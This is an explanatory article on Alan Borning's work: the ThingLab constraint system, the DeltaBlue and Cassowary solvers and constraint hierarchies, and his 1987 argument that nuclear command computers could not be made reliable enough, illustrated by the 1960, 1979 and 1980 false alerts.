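# Alan Borning's work on constraint programming, computer reliability and value sensitive design

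## Borning's career and how ThingLab worked

Alan Borning is an American computer scientist whose early research was in constraint programming, in which people state the relations that must hold and a computer works out how to make them hold. He earned a degree in mathematics at Reed College in Oregon in 1971 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1979. His *Abbreviated Vita* lists Terry Winograd, an artificial intelligence researcher, as his thesis advisor. Borning taught at the University of Washington in Seattle from 1980 to 2016 and is now professor emeritus there. The Association for Computing Machinery made him a Fellow in 2001.

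In his short autobiography, *Alan Borning*, Borning splits his Washington years roughly in half. In the first half he worked on constraint languages and systems, and wrote and spoke about computers and nuclear war. He then moved to human-computer interaction, where he worked on tools for bus riders, a simulation of urban growth, and value sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout the design of technology. He spent sabbaticals at Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England, and at institutions in Melbourne, Hamburg, Accra and Potsdam. His work with the Potsdam group brought him back to constraint languages.

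Borning's constraint research began with ThingLab, his doctoral project. He built it at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) on the Alto, a personal computer developed there, and Xerox issued a revised version of the thesis as a report in July 1979. In *ThingLab*, Borning (1979) called the program a "simulation laboratory" for building and experimenting with working models of geometric figures, electrical circuits or a bridge under load. He had schools in mind and planned for two kinds of user. An experienced user would define the building blocks for a subject, such as resistors and batteries. A beginner would then assemble and explore circuits by picking from menus and moving pictures around the screen.

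### Constraints, Sketchpad and Smalltalk

In *Chapter 1* of the thesis, Borning defines a constraint as a relation that must always be satisfied. His examples include a line that must stay horizontal, a resistor that must obey Ohm's law, and a number in a document that must match the height of a bar in a chart. The relation is separate from any method for making it true. A user can state each relation without thinking about the others, and the system has to work out whether and how they can all hold at once.

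*Chapter 2* gives the example of a temperature converter based on the relation 1.8 × C + 32 = F. An ordinary program needs one procedure to convert Centigrade to Fahrenheit and another to convert back. In ThingLab, the user connects a "times" box, a "plus" box and two constants into a network that works in both directions. If the user enters 100 for Centigrade, the network produces 212 for Fahrenheit, and if the user enters 212 for Fahrenheit, it produces 100 for Centigrade. But the system could also satisfy the equation by changing the 1.8, so Borning had to define a special kind of number that the user can edit but the system cannot change.

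Much of this came from Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's drawing program from the early 1960s. Sketchpad users drew with a light pen and could require that a line be horizontal or that a point lie on a line. Each constraint had an error expression, a formula measuring how far the drawing was from satisfying it, and the program adjusted the drawing to shrink the errors. Borning's other source was Smalltalk, PARC's programming language, which organises a program as objects that send one another messages. A Smalltalk class describes a kind of object, an instance is one object of that kind, and a subclass inherits what its parent class has and adds to it.

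ThingLab extended Sketchpad's geometric constraints to text and numbers, and to objects such as resistors that have both a picture and a voltage. A constraint could also include local methods, short procedures that satisfy it directly. The first versions used only error expressions, and Borning added local methods later, partly to handle text and partly for speed. The other large change was that ThingLab planned how to satisfy a set of constraints and compiled the plan into Smalltalk code.

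### Classes, parts and merges

In ThingLab every object consists of named parts, which have parts of their own. A line has two endpoints, each with an x and a y. The class HorizontalLine is a subclass of Line with one added constraint, which *Chapter 4* sets out in full. The constraint has a rule, that the two endpoints have the same y, and two methods, which copy either y into the other. ThingLab uses the rule to generate a test of whether the two values agree to within one unit of screen resolution, and an error expression, which is the difference between them. Text has no small errors, so its error is 0 if the constraint holds and 1 if it does not.

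When a constraint has several methods, they are listed in order of preference. The midpoint constraint has one method that moves the midpoint halfway between the ends, and two that each move one end to suit the midpoint. Borning listed the midpoint method first so that when someone drags a corner of a figure, the midpoints follow and the other corners stay put. A constraint can also be one-way. For example, if a word must equal a prefix joined to a stem, the system may be allowed to change the word but not the prefix or the stem. ThingLab did not check that a method did what it was supposed to do, so it relied on the person who defined the constraint to get the methods right.

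Parts often overlap, so Borning adopted the idea of merging from Sketchpad. His demonstration rectangle consists of two vertical lines and two horizontal ones, joined at the corners by four merges. After a merge, the two sides share a single point, so the system doesn't have to copy coordinates between them. For a while he used equality constraints instead, which were simpler but too slow. Users also apply ready-made constraints by merging. If a user lays a HorizontalLine over an ordinary line and merges the two, the ordinary line has to stay level.

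To find out which constraints a change might disturb, ThingLab names every part by a path from its owner, such as "side3 point1 x" for the x coordinate of one end of the rectangle's right-hand side. *Chapter 3* explains that two paths overlap when they are identical or one is the other with more names added at the end. For example, "side3" overlaps "side3 point1", but "side3 point1" does not overlap "side3 point2". Two constraints can interfere if their paths overlap.

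### From a request to a compiled plan

One demonstration in the thesis concerns a theorem about quadrilaterals. The user draws any four-sided figure, attaches a midpoint to each side and joins neighbouring midpoints with lines. These lines form a parallelogram, and remain one as the user drags a corner, even when the quadrilateral turns inside out. When the user first tries to drag a corner, there is a long pause while ThingLab plans.

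Borning had ThingLab plan first because the values in a drawing change every time the screen refreshes, while its structure changes only when someone adds or deletes a part or a constraint. A plan that depends only on the structure works for thousands of changes of value. *Chapter 5* describes how ThingLab makes one such plan for the rectangle. Suppose, for example, that the user drags the right-hand side 10 units to the right and 5 units up.

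ThingLab first splits the request into two smaller ones, to move the top right corner and to move the bottom right corner. It then collects the three constraints that these moves might violate. One keeps the right side vertical, and the other two keep the top and bottom horizontal. Each constraint has two methods, so there are six candidate steps. ThingLab doesn't collect the constraint on the left side, because it involves only the x coordinates of the left corners, which none of the six steps would change.

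The constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy the constraints, treats the user's request as a preference. It puts the request first in the plan and records a preference for leaving the right-hand corners alone. It then uses propagation of degrees of freedom, looking for a part free enough to be adjusted to satisfy all its constraints, whatever happens elsewhere. The solver sets that part aside to be computed last, drops the constraints it satisfies, and looks again, since another part may now be free enough. Borning had no good definition of freedom for things like text, so he used a crude test that counts a part as free enough if only one constraint affects it.

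In the rectangle example, all six candidate steps pass the test, so the solver chooses among them by its preference for leaving the right-hand corners alone. It sets the height of the top left corner from the top right, and the height of the bottom left from the bottom right, which satisfies both horizontal constraints. The vertical constraint on the right side is still on the list, so the solver adds a step for it too, although the step changes nothing because both ends have just moved by the same amount. Borning conceded that the solver was "not smart enough" to notice this. The finished plan has five steps. It moves the right-hand corners as asked and raises the left-hand corners by 5 without changing their x, so the rectangle ends up 10 units wider.

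A constraint can override a preference. For example, if one end of a horizontal line is anchored and the user drags the other, the plan moves the free end to the cursor and then resets the end's height, so it follows the cursor sideways but not up or down.

The second technique, propagation of known states, starts from the opposite end, with parts whose values will be known when the plan runs. The solver looks for constraints that determine another value from these in one step, then uses the new values to find more. If several constraints determine the same value, the solver uses one and compiles a check on the rest.

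In some sets of constraints, each unknown depends on another unknown in a circle, so neither kind of propagation can start. ThingLab then falls back on relaxation, a method taken from Sketchpad. Relaxation adjusts each number in turn, estimating how the errors change as the number changes and choosing the adjustment that makes them smallest. It repeats this until every error is below a cutoff or the errors stop shrinking. The method is slow and works only on numbers, and only where a straight-line approximation to the constraints is good enough, so ThingLab warns the user whenever it uses relaxation.

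ThingLab turns the plan into a Smalltalk procedure, whatever mixture of techniques it uses, and stores it under the request that prompted it. Because the plan refers to parts by path and not by their location in memory, the same procedure works for every rectangle of that class. It can also work for an object made of two rectangles. When the user drags a side of one of them, ThingLab finds that no constraint links the two and reuses the existing plan. When the structure of a class changes, ThingLab discards all of that class's plans, including those the change does not affect.

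### The voltage divider

Propagation fails on an electrical circuit called a voltage divider, which has two resistors in series across a battery. The voltage at the point between the resistors is a fraction of the battery's. Borning's version also has an ammeter, a voltmeter and wires, all ideal. He gave no values when he worked through the solver's steps, so this example uses a 10-volt battery and resistors of 2 and 3 ohms.

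The solver can work out part of the circuit from known states. The ground is at 0 volts by definition, so the battery's constraint puts its other terminal at 10 volts. The ammeter has no voltage drop across it, so the top of the 2-ohm resistor is also at 10 volts. The voltmeter draws no current. In this circuit, propagation of degrees of freedom lets the solver leave the meters' displays until the end, because each has only one constraint on it.

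What remains is the voltage V between the resistors and the current I that flows through both. Ohm's law gives one equation for each resistor:

10 − V = 2 × I

V − 0 = 3 × I

The solver could use either equation to find V from I or I from V, but it stalls because neither value is known. Someone who knows school algebra would add the two equations to get 10 = 5 × I, then solve for I. Propagation can't add equations because it handles one constraint at a time, and ThingLab had no symbolic algebra.

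So ThingLab uses relaxation, but reduces the work by adjusting only one unknown. It picks the one with the most constraints linking it to other unknowns, here the current in the second resistor, and guesses its value. Everything else then follows by propagation. If the guess is 1 amp, the second equation puts V at 3 volts. The first resistor then has 7 volts across it where Ohm's law allows 2, an error of 5 volts. Each extra amp reduces the error by 5 volts, so the correction is 1 amp and the answer is 2 amps. One correction is enough for equations this simple, but in general the solver has to repeat the process several times.

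The user can avoid relaxation by telling the system something it could not derive. Borning defined a class called SeriesResistors, which holds two resistors and an imaginary third one equivalent to the pair. Its constraint makes the third resistance the sum of the other two, and its merges give the third resistor the same end points and the same current. When the user lays this over the circuit, it adds a 5-ohm resistor with 10 volts at one end and 0 at the other. Ohm's law gives the current through it in one step, as 10 / 5 = 2 amps. The same current flows through the 2-ohm resistor, which therefore drops 4 volts, leaving the midpoint at 6 volts. This is consistent with the 3-ohm resistor, where the current is also 6 / 3 = 2 amps.

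The original constraints already implied 2 amps and 6 volts, so the extra resistor adds no information. It helps because it puts the same facts into a form that one-step deduction can use. The thesis applies the same approach to a quadratic equation. Given a network for X² − 6X + 9 = 0, ThingLab found X = 3 by relaxation. When the user changed the 9 to 10, it reported that it could not satisfy the constraints, because the roots were now complex. Adding the quadratic formula as a further constraint removed the need for relaxation but required an arbitrary choice between the two roots.

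The user has to know when such redundant views apply. Treating two resistors as one is wrong if a significant current leaves the point between them, and ThingLab could not check this in advance, so the conflict would appear only when the plan ran. Redundancy also interferes with the crude test for freedom, because a part with two equivalent constraints no longer counts as having only one.

Borning took both the technique and the example from Guy Steele and Gerald Sussman, who were developing a constraint language at MIT in the same years. The two projects had independently developed nearly the same way of representing objects and their shared parts. Steele and Sussman's system recorded the reasons for each conclusion, so unlike ThingLab, it could trace a contradiction to the constraints responsible. But ThingLab had graphics, subclasses, constraints on text, and preferences as well as absolute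 requirements. It also compiled its plans, while the MIT system interpreted its constraints afresh.

### What ThingLab could not do

Borning distinguished what a user can express as a constraint from what a system can satisfy. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. A user can ask in a few lines for positive whole numbers x, y and z, and a whole number n greater than 2, such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. To answer, the system would have to find such numbers or prove that there are none, and in 1979 nobody had done either. A simpler example is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. Relaxation doesn't work there because no straight-line approximation fits, and ThingLab had no way to search through the possibilities. But where there are no circularities, or where one-step deductions can break them, propagation always gives a correct result, in time proportional to that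 of running the local methods.

ThingLab also had no general way to state constraints that involved time or order, or that applied only under certain conditions. A user could not say, for example, that a rocket's next position depends on its present position and speed. In *Chapter 6* Borning sketched a language that would allow both kinds of constraint. Constraints could switch on "when" a condition became true, and words such as "current" and "next" would refer to successive states. A rocket could then fly for as long as the user held down a button. Borning had built none of this, and he warned that some of the proposals would doubtless prove unworkable. In the same chapter he called for an explicit way to mark a constraint as only a preference and to rank preferences, an idea that he and his colleagues developed at Washington.

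For many years Borning believed ThingLab's source code was lost, but he had saved it on an Alto disk pack, which someone later bought along with many others from a surplus store in the San Francisco Bay Area. Vanessa Freudenberg and Dan Ingalls wrote a Smalltalk-78 emulator in JavaScript, and in 2015 the original ThingLab ran again in a web browser. Borning tells the story in *ThingLab then and now*, where he also presents a reproduction he wrote in the summer of 2026, which began as a small experiment in AI-assisted programming. It keeps the look of the 1979 system and fixes a fault in the original's relaxation, which could become unstable when the user made too large a change. It also adds two solvers from his Washington years.

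## Constraint hierarchies and the solvers built at Washington

A set of constraints may have no solution, or it may have many, in which case the system has to pick one. ThingLab had a few built-in preferences, such as leaving parts alone unless they had to move, but no general way for users to say which constraints mattered more.

In 1987 Borning, Robert Duisberg, Bjorn Freeman-Benson, Axel Kramer and Michael Woolf described an overhaul of ThingLab's solver that added what they called a constraint hierarchy, a set of constraints in which some are required and the rest are preferences ranked by strength. Borning, Maher and colleagues (1989), in *Constraint Hierarchies and Logic Programming*, applied the idea to languages that combine logical rules with constraints, which until then had mostly allowed only requirements. Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson (1992) presented the full theory in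 *Constraint hierarchies*, where they compared several methods of choosing among competing solutions and proved how these methods relate to one another.

*An Incremental Constraint Solver* (Freeman-Benson, Maloney and Borning, 1990) illustrates the rankings with a music editor. Required constraints tie each note's height on the staff to its pitch, and its starting time to the end of the previous note. Weak preferences keep every note's pitch, duration and position as they are. When the user drags a note, the editor adds stronger preferences that tie the note to the mouse, and it removes them when the user lets go. The note follows the mouse because these preferences outrank the weak ones, and the score stays correct because the required constraints outrank all preferences.

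### Choosing between solutions

The theory first throws out every solution that breaks a required constraint. It then compares the remaining ones using a comparator, a rule that decides whether one solution is better than another. The best solutions are those that no other can beat:

S₀ = all solutions that satisfy every required constraint

S = all solutions in S₀ for which no other solution in S₀ is better

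Most comparators rely on an error function, which gives a non-negative number for how far a solution is from satisfying a constraint. The simplest kind gives 0 if the constraint holds and 1 if it doesn't. Another kind measures distance, so the error for x = 5 is |x − 5|. The choice matters for inequalities. Suppose x must lie between 10 and 20 and there is a weak preference for x = 5. No allowed value satisfies the preference, so they are all equally bad by the 0-or-1 measure, but x = 10 is the best by distance.

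A comparator works through the levels of the hierarchy from the strongest down, and a weaker level counts only if the stronger ones are tied. Barták (1998) sets out the main kinds in *Constraint Hierarchies*, a chapter of an online guide to constraint programming. A locally-better comparator compares the errors for each constraint separately. One solution is better than another if their errors are the same at all the stronger levels and, at the next level, at least one error is smaller and none is larger. A globally-better comparator combines the errors at each level into one number, and the solution with the smaller number is better. The number may be a weighted sum of the errors (weighted-sum-better) or of their squares (least-squares-better).

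Borning, in *Constraints from Sketchpad to Apple Auto Layout*, a set of lecture slides, gives a small hierarchy in which all of these agree:

- required: x + y = 10
- strong: x = 8
- weak: x = 0
- weak: y = 0

The requirement allows every pair of numbers that adds up to 10. The strong preference then sets x to 8, which forces y to be 2. Both weak preferences fail, with errors of 8 and 2, but they don't affect the result because the strong level has already narrowed the solutions to one, (8, 2).

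The comparators part ways when two preferences of equal strength conflict. Suppose that x + y = 10 is required, and that x = 0 and y = 0 are both strong. The errors are then |x| and |y|. With equal weights, some of the candidates compare as follows:

| Solution (x, y) | Strong preferences satisfied | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| (2, 8) | 0 | 10 | 68 |
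| (5, 5) | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The sum of the errors is 10 at every point on the line segment from (0, 10) to (10, 0), so a weighted-sum comparator ranks these points equally. Cassowary, a solver from Borning's group that minimises this sum, returns one of the two endpoints. Least squares penalises large errors more heavily and gives (5, 5). Under a locally-better comparator that measures distance, every point on the segment is a solution, because moving along it reduces one error only by increasing the other. With the 0-or-1 measure, only the endpoints are solutions, since each satisfies one preference and the points between satisfy neither.

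None of these answers is right for every use. In *Solving Linear Arithmetic Constraints for User Interface Applications*, Borning, Marriott and colleagues recommended least squares for laying out trees, graphs and collections of windows, where preferences normally conflict and a compromise looks better than one large error. The locally-better rule accepts more solutions, so a solver for it is easier to write and to combine with other solvers.

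Sometimes there is no best solution. Barták's example requires x > 0 and prefers x = 0. If errors are measured as distances, half of any positive x is a better solution than x, so the search never ends. This cannot happen with the 0-or-1 measure, or when only finitely many solutions meet the requirements. Borning and Freeman-Benson noted in *Practical Constraint Systems for Building Interactive Applications* that computers usually meet the second condition because they store numbers with limited precision.

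### DeltaBlue

Preferences make solving harder when constraints are added or removed. If the only constraint is a weak one that x = 3, the answer is 3. Adding a strong constraint that x = 7 changes the answer to 7, which the solver can't reach by narrowing down the old answer. Barták concluded that, in general, a solver has to start over. In a drawing program, though, most changes affect only a few constraints, so DeltaBlue, the subject of the 1990 paper, repairs its last solution.

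DeltaBlue uses local propagation, with methods like ThingLab's. The constraint c = a + b has three methods, one to compute each variable. DeltaBlue chooses which constraints to satisfy, by which method and in what order. It uses the locally-better comparator with the 0-or-1 measure, which Freeman-Benson and colleagues chose because it gives plausible answers with a reasonable amount of computation. To ensure that every variable has a value, DeltaBlue gives each one an invisible constraint to stay the same, weaker than any constraint a program can add.

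The solver also stores a "walkabout strength" with each variable, which is the strength of the weakest constraint it could give up to set the variable differently. DeltaBlue calculates this by comparing the strength of the constraint that currently determines the variable with the walkabout strengths of that constraint's inputs, and taking the weakest. The solver can then determine whether a new constraint will fit by checking only the variables that constraint involves.

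To add a constraint, DeltaBlue goes through these steps:

1. It finds the constraint's output variable with the weakest walkabout strength. If the new constraint is no stronger than that, it stays unsatisfied, or if it is required, DeltaBlue stops and reports a conflict.
2. It uses the new constraint to set that variable, and updates the walkabout strengths of everything that depends on it.
3. If another constraint was setting the variable before, DeltaBlue takes that constraint out and tries to add it back in the same way, perhaps in another direction.

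For example, suppose a strong constraint sets A to 3, a weak one makes B equal to A, and required ones make C equal to B and D equal to C. All four variables are then 3. B, C and D each have a weak walkabout strength, because the solver could change any of them by giving up the weak constraint between A and B.

Now the program adds a strong constraint that D = 5. Strong constraints override weak ones, so DeltaBlue sets D to 5, which displaces the constraint between C and D. That constraint is required, so DeltaBlue satisfies it again by running it backwards, which sets C to 5. This displaces the constraint between B and C, which DeltaBlue also reverses, setting B to 5. The weak constraint between A and B stays unsatisfied because it is weaker than the constraints that determine A and B, and DeltaBlue stops with A at 3 and the rest at 5.

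When the program removes D = 5, D's walkabout strength drops to the very weak level of its invisible preference. The walkabout strengths of C and B depend on D's, so they drop to the same level. DeltaBlue then looks for unsatisfied constraints on these variables, strongest first, and finds the weak one between A and B. It can now satisfy this constraint, and the values all return to 3.

Freeman-Benson and colleagues proved that if DeltaBlue finishes without reporting an error, no other solution is better according to DeltaBlue's comparator. The proof uses blocked constraints, which are unsatisfied constraints stronger than the walkabout strength of a variable they could set. They showed that no solution is better than one without blocked constraints, and that DeltaBlue never leaves a constraint blocked after adding or removing one.

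Repairing a solution takes more bookkeeping per constraint than starting afresh, so DeltaBlue is slower than Blue, which solves everything each time, when a change affects nearly every constraint. According to the 1990 paper, both could solve dozens of constraints in seconds. For larger interfaces, the group wrote a compiler that replaced finished parts with faster procedures. Like ThingLab, DeltaBlue could save a plan and reuse it while the user kept dragging the same object.

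The group used DeltaBlue in ThingLab II, a successor to ThingLab for building user interfaces, and in Voyeur, which drew animated pictures of parallel programs to help people find bugs.

DeltaBlue's main limitation was that it could not solve constraints that form a cycle. Suppose a window is 300 pixels wide, its two panes must fill it, and the left pane must be twice as wide as the right. The widths should be 200 and 100, but each constraint can compute one pane's width only from the other's. ThingLab had the same problem with the voltage divider and fell back on relaxation, while DeltaBlue stops and reports a cycle.

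Cycles were common. Borning, Marriott and colleagues found that cycles often arose when a programmer added a redundant constraint, and that they seemed unavoidable in complicated layouts. A programmer could sometimes remove them by careful analysis, but constraints were meant to spare people that kind of work. The basic version of DeltaBlue also could not handle inequalities such as x > 5, which limit a value without fixing it. Programmers need inequalities to specify that one thing in an interface is inside another or to the left of it.

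### Cassowary

Cassowary handles both cycles and inequalities, as long as the constraints are linear, meaning they add up variables multiplied by constants. Borning developed it with Greg Badros at Washington and with Kim Marriott and Peter Stuckey in Melbourne. Marriott, Stuckey, Yi Xiao and Borning described Cassowary in 1997, alongside a least-squares solver called QOCA.

Cassowary is based on the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s to minimize a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The algorithm turns each inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative "slack" variable, so x ≤ 10 becomes x + s = 10. The allowed solutions form a region with flat sides, and the smallest value, if there is one, is always at some corner. Simplex moves from one corner to a better one until none is better. Each move is called a pivot. Because simplex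 stops at a corner, Cassowary gives an endpoint in the example above and never (5, 5).

Several people, including Borning, had tried putting an ordinary simplex package in an interface, but it was too slow. The standard algorithm also doesn't allow variables with negative values, which are common in interfaces. Cassowary allows them by keeping the variables that can be negative in a separate table, which it leaves out of the search for the best corner.

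Preferences needed another change, because an error such as |x − 50| is not linear. Cassowary writes a preference for x = 50 as x = 50 + p − q, where p and q can't be negative. The error is p if x is too big and q if x is too small. Cassowary minimises the sum of these errors, weighted by strength. It keeps a separate total for each strength and compares the totals in order, starting with the strongest, because with ordinary numbers as weights, enough weak errors could add up to more than a strong one.

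The slides follow a drag step by step. A horizontal line has its left end L at 30, its midpoint M at 45 and its right end R at 60. The required constraints are:

2 × M = L + R

L + 10 ≤ R

R ≤ 100

L ≥ −100

The left end, L, and the right end, R, have weak preferences for staying where they are. When the user drags the midpoint to 50, with strong preference, Cassowary leaves L at 30 and moves R to 70. Moving only L, or splitting the movement between the two ends, would have given the same total error.

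The user then drags the midpoint to 60. Only some of the constants in the constraints have changed, so Cassowary updates those in its tables and reads off the new answer, with R at 90, without searching. But if the user then jumps to 90, the same update would put R at 150, beyond the limit of 100. Cassowary then uses a variant called dual simplex, which starts from an answer that would be best if it didn't break a constraint and moves to the best one that breaks none. One pivot puts R at 100 and L at 80. If the user instead slid the midpoint from 50 to 95 one pixel at a time, Cassowary would need only one pivot, when R hit the limit.

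QOCA uses least squares, which spreads the error between the two ends of the same line. The line therefore keeps its length as it moves and shrinks only after it reaches the limit, whereas with Cassowary it grows until it reaches the limit. QOCA uses ordinary numbers as weights, so a strong preference doesn't completely override the weak ones, but Borning and colleagues chose weights that kept the discrepancy below one pixel.

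They timed both solvers on two problems, one with 300 constraints and 300 variables and one with 900 of each. They measured how long it took to add a constraint, to delete one, and to find a new solution as a point moved. QOCA was written in C++ and ran on a Sun workstation. Cassowary was written in Smalltalk and ran on an IBM ThinkPad laptop, and because it treated preferences as separate constraints, its smaller problem had 602 constraints. The group warned against comparing the results directly but judged both solvers "eminently practical" for interactive graphics. QOCA was more sophisticated and, at the time, much faster. Cassowary was simpler, and a programmer who knew the simplex algorithm could reasonably expect to write a new version from the paper.

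### The case for one-way constraints

Most interface builders used one-way constraints, which are much simpler. Like a formula in a spreadsheet cell, a one-way constraint computes one value from others, and never the reverse. Wybrow, Marriott and colleagues (2003) acknowledged in *The Usefulness of Constraints for Diagram Editing* that one-way solvers are easy to write and extremely fast, and that the formula can be any function. An efficient multi-way solver, which can compute any of a constraint's variables from the others, is much harder to write and may require skill in numerical programming. Borning and Freeman-Benson conceded in their tutorial that solvers with hierarchies were also harder to understand, and that nobody had completely solved the problem of debugging them.

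Borning's group replied that multi-way constraints suited many interfaces better and need not be slower. In *Multi-Garnet*, Sannella and Borning (1992) added multi-way constraints and hierarchies to Garnet, a widely used toolkit that had only one-way constraints. Sannella, Maloney and colleagues (1993) drew on experience with DeltaBlue in two toolkits for *Multi-way versus One-way Constraints in User Interfaces*. They argued that people preferred one-way constraints largely because they were widely believed to be more efficient, and gave measurements in which multi-way solvers were competitive. This answered the objection about speed for constraints that DeltaBlue could handle, but it did not make the solvers any easier to write or debug.

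Wybrow and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first usability study to compare one-way and multi-way constraints, and they gave a practical reason to want the multi-way kind. Microsoft's diagram editor Visio lets a user line up shapes by gluing them to a guideline. If the user moves the guideline, the shapes follow. But if the user moves a shape, it comes unglued, because the constraint only computes the shape's position from the guideline's. This happens even when the user slides the shape along the guideline and it still looks aligned. With a multi-way constraint, moving a shape would move the guideline and the other shapes too.

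Some of this was due to design choices rather than to one-way constraints. If a Visio user lined up a shape with one guideline vertically and then with another horizontally, Visio silently dropped the first alignment. One-way constraints can maintain both alignments, since one sets the shape's x and the other its y. Wybrow and colleagues called dropping the first a bad design choice. Still, one-way constraints remained the norm. In *Lessons learned about one-way, dataflow constraints*, Vander Zanden, Halterman and colleagues (2001) described them as common in graphical toolkits, programming environments and circuit applications.

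### Adoption and Babelsberg

By the mid-1990s DeltaBlue had users outside the university, including researchers at Hewlett-Packard, Apple and Germany's national computer science laboratory. Borning and Freeman-Benson also built a commercial constraint library for IBM's version of Smalltalk. *The OTI Constraint Solver* (1995) describes this library, which used local propagation where it could and passed cycles of constraints to other solvers.

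Cassowary reached far more people through Apple. According to a July 2011 announcement on the University of Washington's *UW Constraint-Based Systems* page, Cassowary had become the layout engine in Lion, that year's version of the Macintosh operating system. Apple calls its constraint-based layout system Auto Layout. The university no longer supports its own code for Cassowary or DeltaBlue.

Borning's group also worked on adding constraints to programming languages. An ordinary object-oriented program changes the values stored in its objects as it runs, while languages that combine logic with constraints usually don't let values change, and each new constraint only narrows what a value can be. In an interactive program, an assignment can break a constraint that the solver must then restore, as when someone entered a new temperature in ThingLab's converter. Kaleidoscope, which Freeman-Benson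 and Borning (1992) discussed in *Integrating Constraints with an Object-Oriented Language*, was the group's first language to combine constraints with objects and assignments.

Borning returned to the subject two decades later with researchers at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. They developed Babelsberg, a language that adds constraints to object-oriented programming. By July 2014, Cassowary was one of the solvers Babelsberg programmers could choose.

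## The 1987 argument about computer failure and nuclear war

While developing constraint hierarchies in the 1980s, Borning also studied the computers that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on to detect a nuclear attack and pass on launch orders. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Borning (1987) asked how much it was safe to depend on these computers.

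Borning's 1987 argument grew out of a graduate seminar at the University of Washington in autumn 1982. In 1984, he presented parts of an early version at the Fourth Congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in Espoo, Finland. IPPNW's *1984 Espoo Congress declaration* (1984) called for a complete halt to nuclear weapons testing. The physicians' newsletter printed the early version in October 1984, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it.

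Borning also had support from members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which he had helped found. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the group to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox PARC, where Borning had built ThingLab. Severo Ornstein, who had begun his career working on a military air-defence system, started the list with other PARC researchers who were worried about nuclear war. People from Stanford joined, and the group chose its name in 1982. Borning later served on its board for four years.

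CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as medical experts. CPSR's members debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it wouldn't work. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, favoured technical arguments, which dominated its early work. CPSR had about 3,100 members at its peak in 1988–89. It then shrank as the Cold War ended and its focus moved to privacy and civil liberties. It dissolved in 2013.

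### Three false alerts

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Officers called NORAD, the warning centre in Colorado, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed Soviet land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, screens at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

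The duty controller in Nebraska ordered about 100 B-52 bomber crews to start their engines so they could take off before any warheads landed. Missile crews went on higher alert, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Meanwhile, the senior duty officers at the three centres conferred. They doubted the attack was real because NORAD saw nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and each centre was receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

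NORAD left the system as it was to see if the error would recur, and three days later it did. Investigators traced it to a cheap chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other centres. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same form as attack messages, but with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros, turning the filler messages into attack warnings. The messages carried none of the standard checks that let a receiver detect corrupted data, which Borning called "a grave oversight".

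The alert of 9 November 1979 had a different cause. A test tape containing a simulated attack went into a NORAD computer that someone had mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. Borning treated this as operator error, but the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* reports that a Pentagon investigator could never reproduce the fault that sent the tape's data to the warning centres.

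On 5 October 1960, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon when they wrote the specification, which states what the system should do in each circumstance. No part had failed and no operator had made a mistake, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the alarm.

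Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. People had enough time to notice that a computer was wrong, and NORAD's procedures required a second, independent system, such as radar, to confirm an attack.

### Why better engineering would not be enough

Borning argued that people can be confident in a complex system only after it has been tested in actual use for some time. Simulations expose some faults, but the worst problems come from circumstances that designers didn't anticipate and so didn't test for. For example, the designers of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, meant it to survive any single hardware fault, but after it had run for several years, one fault brought down the whole network in October 1980. The first space shuttle carried four identical computers and a fifth as backup to make it more reliable,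 but the need to coordinate them created a new way to fail. A patch for an earlier bug left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step, and this delayed the launch.

No one can fully test nuclear command systems in this way. Everyday operation would soon reveal a problem like the moon setting off a false alarm, but the systems also have to work when both sides are on high alert, and repeatedly creating crises to test them would be unacceptably dangerous. The highest level of American warning conference, which brings in the president, had never met.

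Engineers were even less able to test systems for nuclear war itself. A warhead exploding high in the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse that can cripple computers and power lines. After a 1962 test in the Pacific, streetlights failed 800 miles away in Hawaii. A treaty ended atmospheric tests the next year, so engineers had to rely on simulators and underground explosions. Meanwhile, electronics became more sensitive to the pulse. Carter (1985), writing in *Scientific American*, likewise concluded that even with good equipment and training, some uncertainty would always remain about how command systems would perform in a nuclear war.

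A mathematical proof of correctness can show without testing that a program meets its specification. In 1987 researchers could do this for simple compilers but not for programs as complex as those that analysed satellite warnings. Borning's main objection was that even with better methods, a proof could only compare two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, and could not show that the specification matched what people intended. The 1960 system could have been proved correct with the moon still missing from its specification. Borning suggested "proof of relative consistency" as a better name.

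Borning accepted that a proof could show that a specification doesn't contradict itself, or that it gives an action for every input on a list. But no proof could show that the list included every event that might matter.

The remaining safeguard was human judgment, which takes time. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and American radars could detect it about halfway through its flight. But the Pershing II missiles in Western Europe would give the Soviet Union 12 minutes or less. With less time and more data, commanders would have to rely on computers to combine reports from many sensors, and would have fewer chances to check the results. People also make poorer decisions under such pressure.

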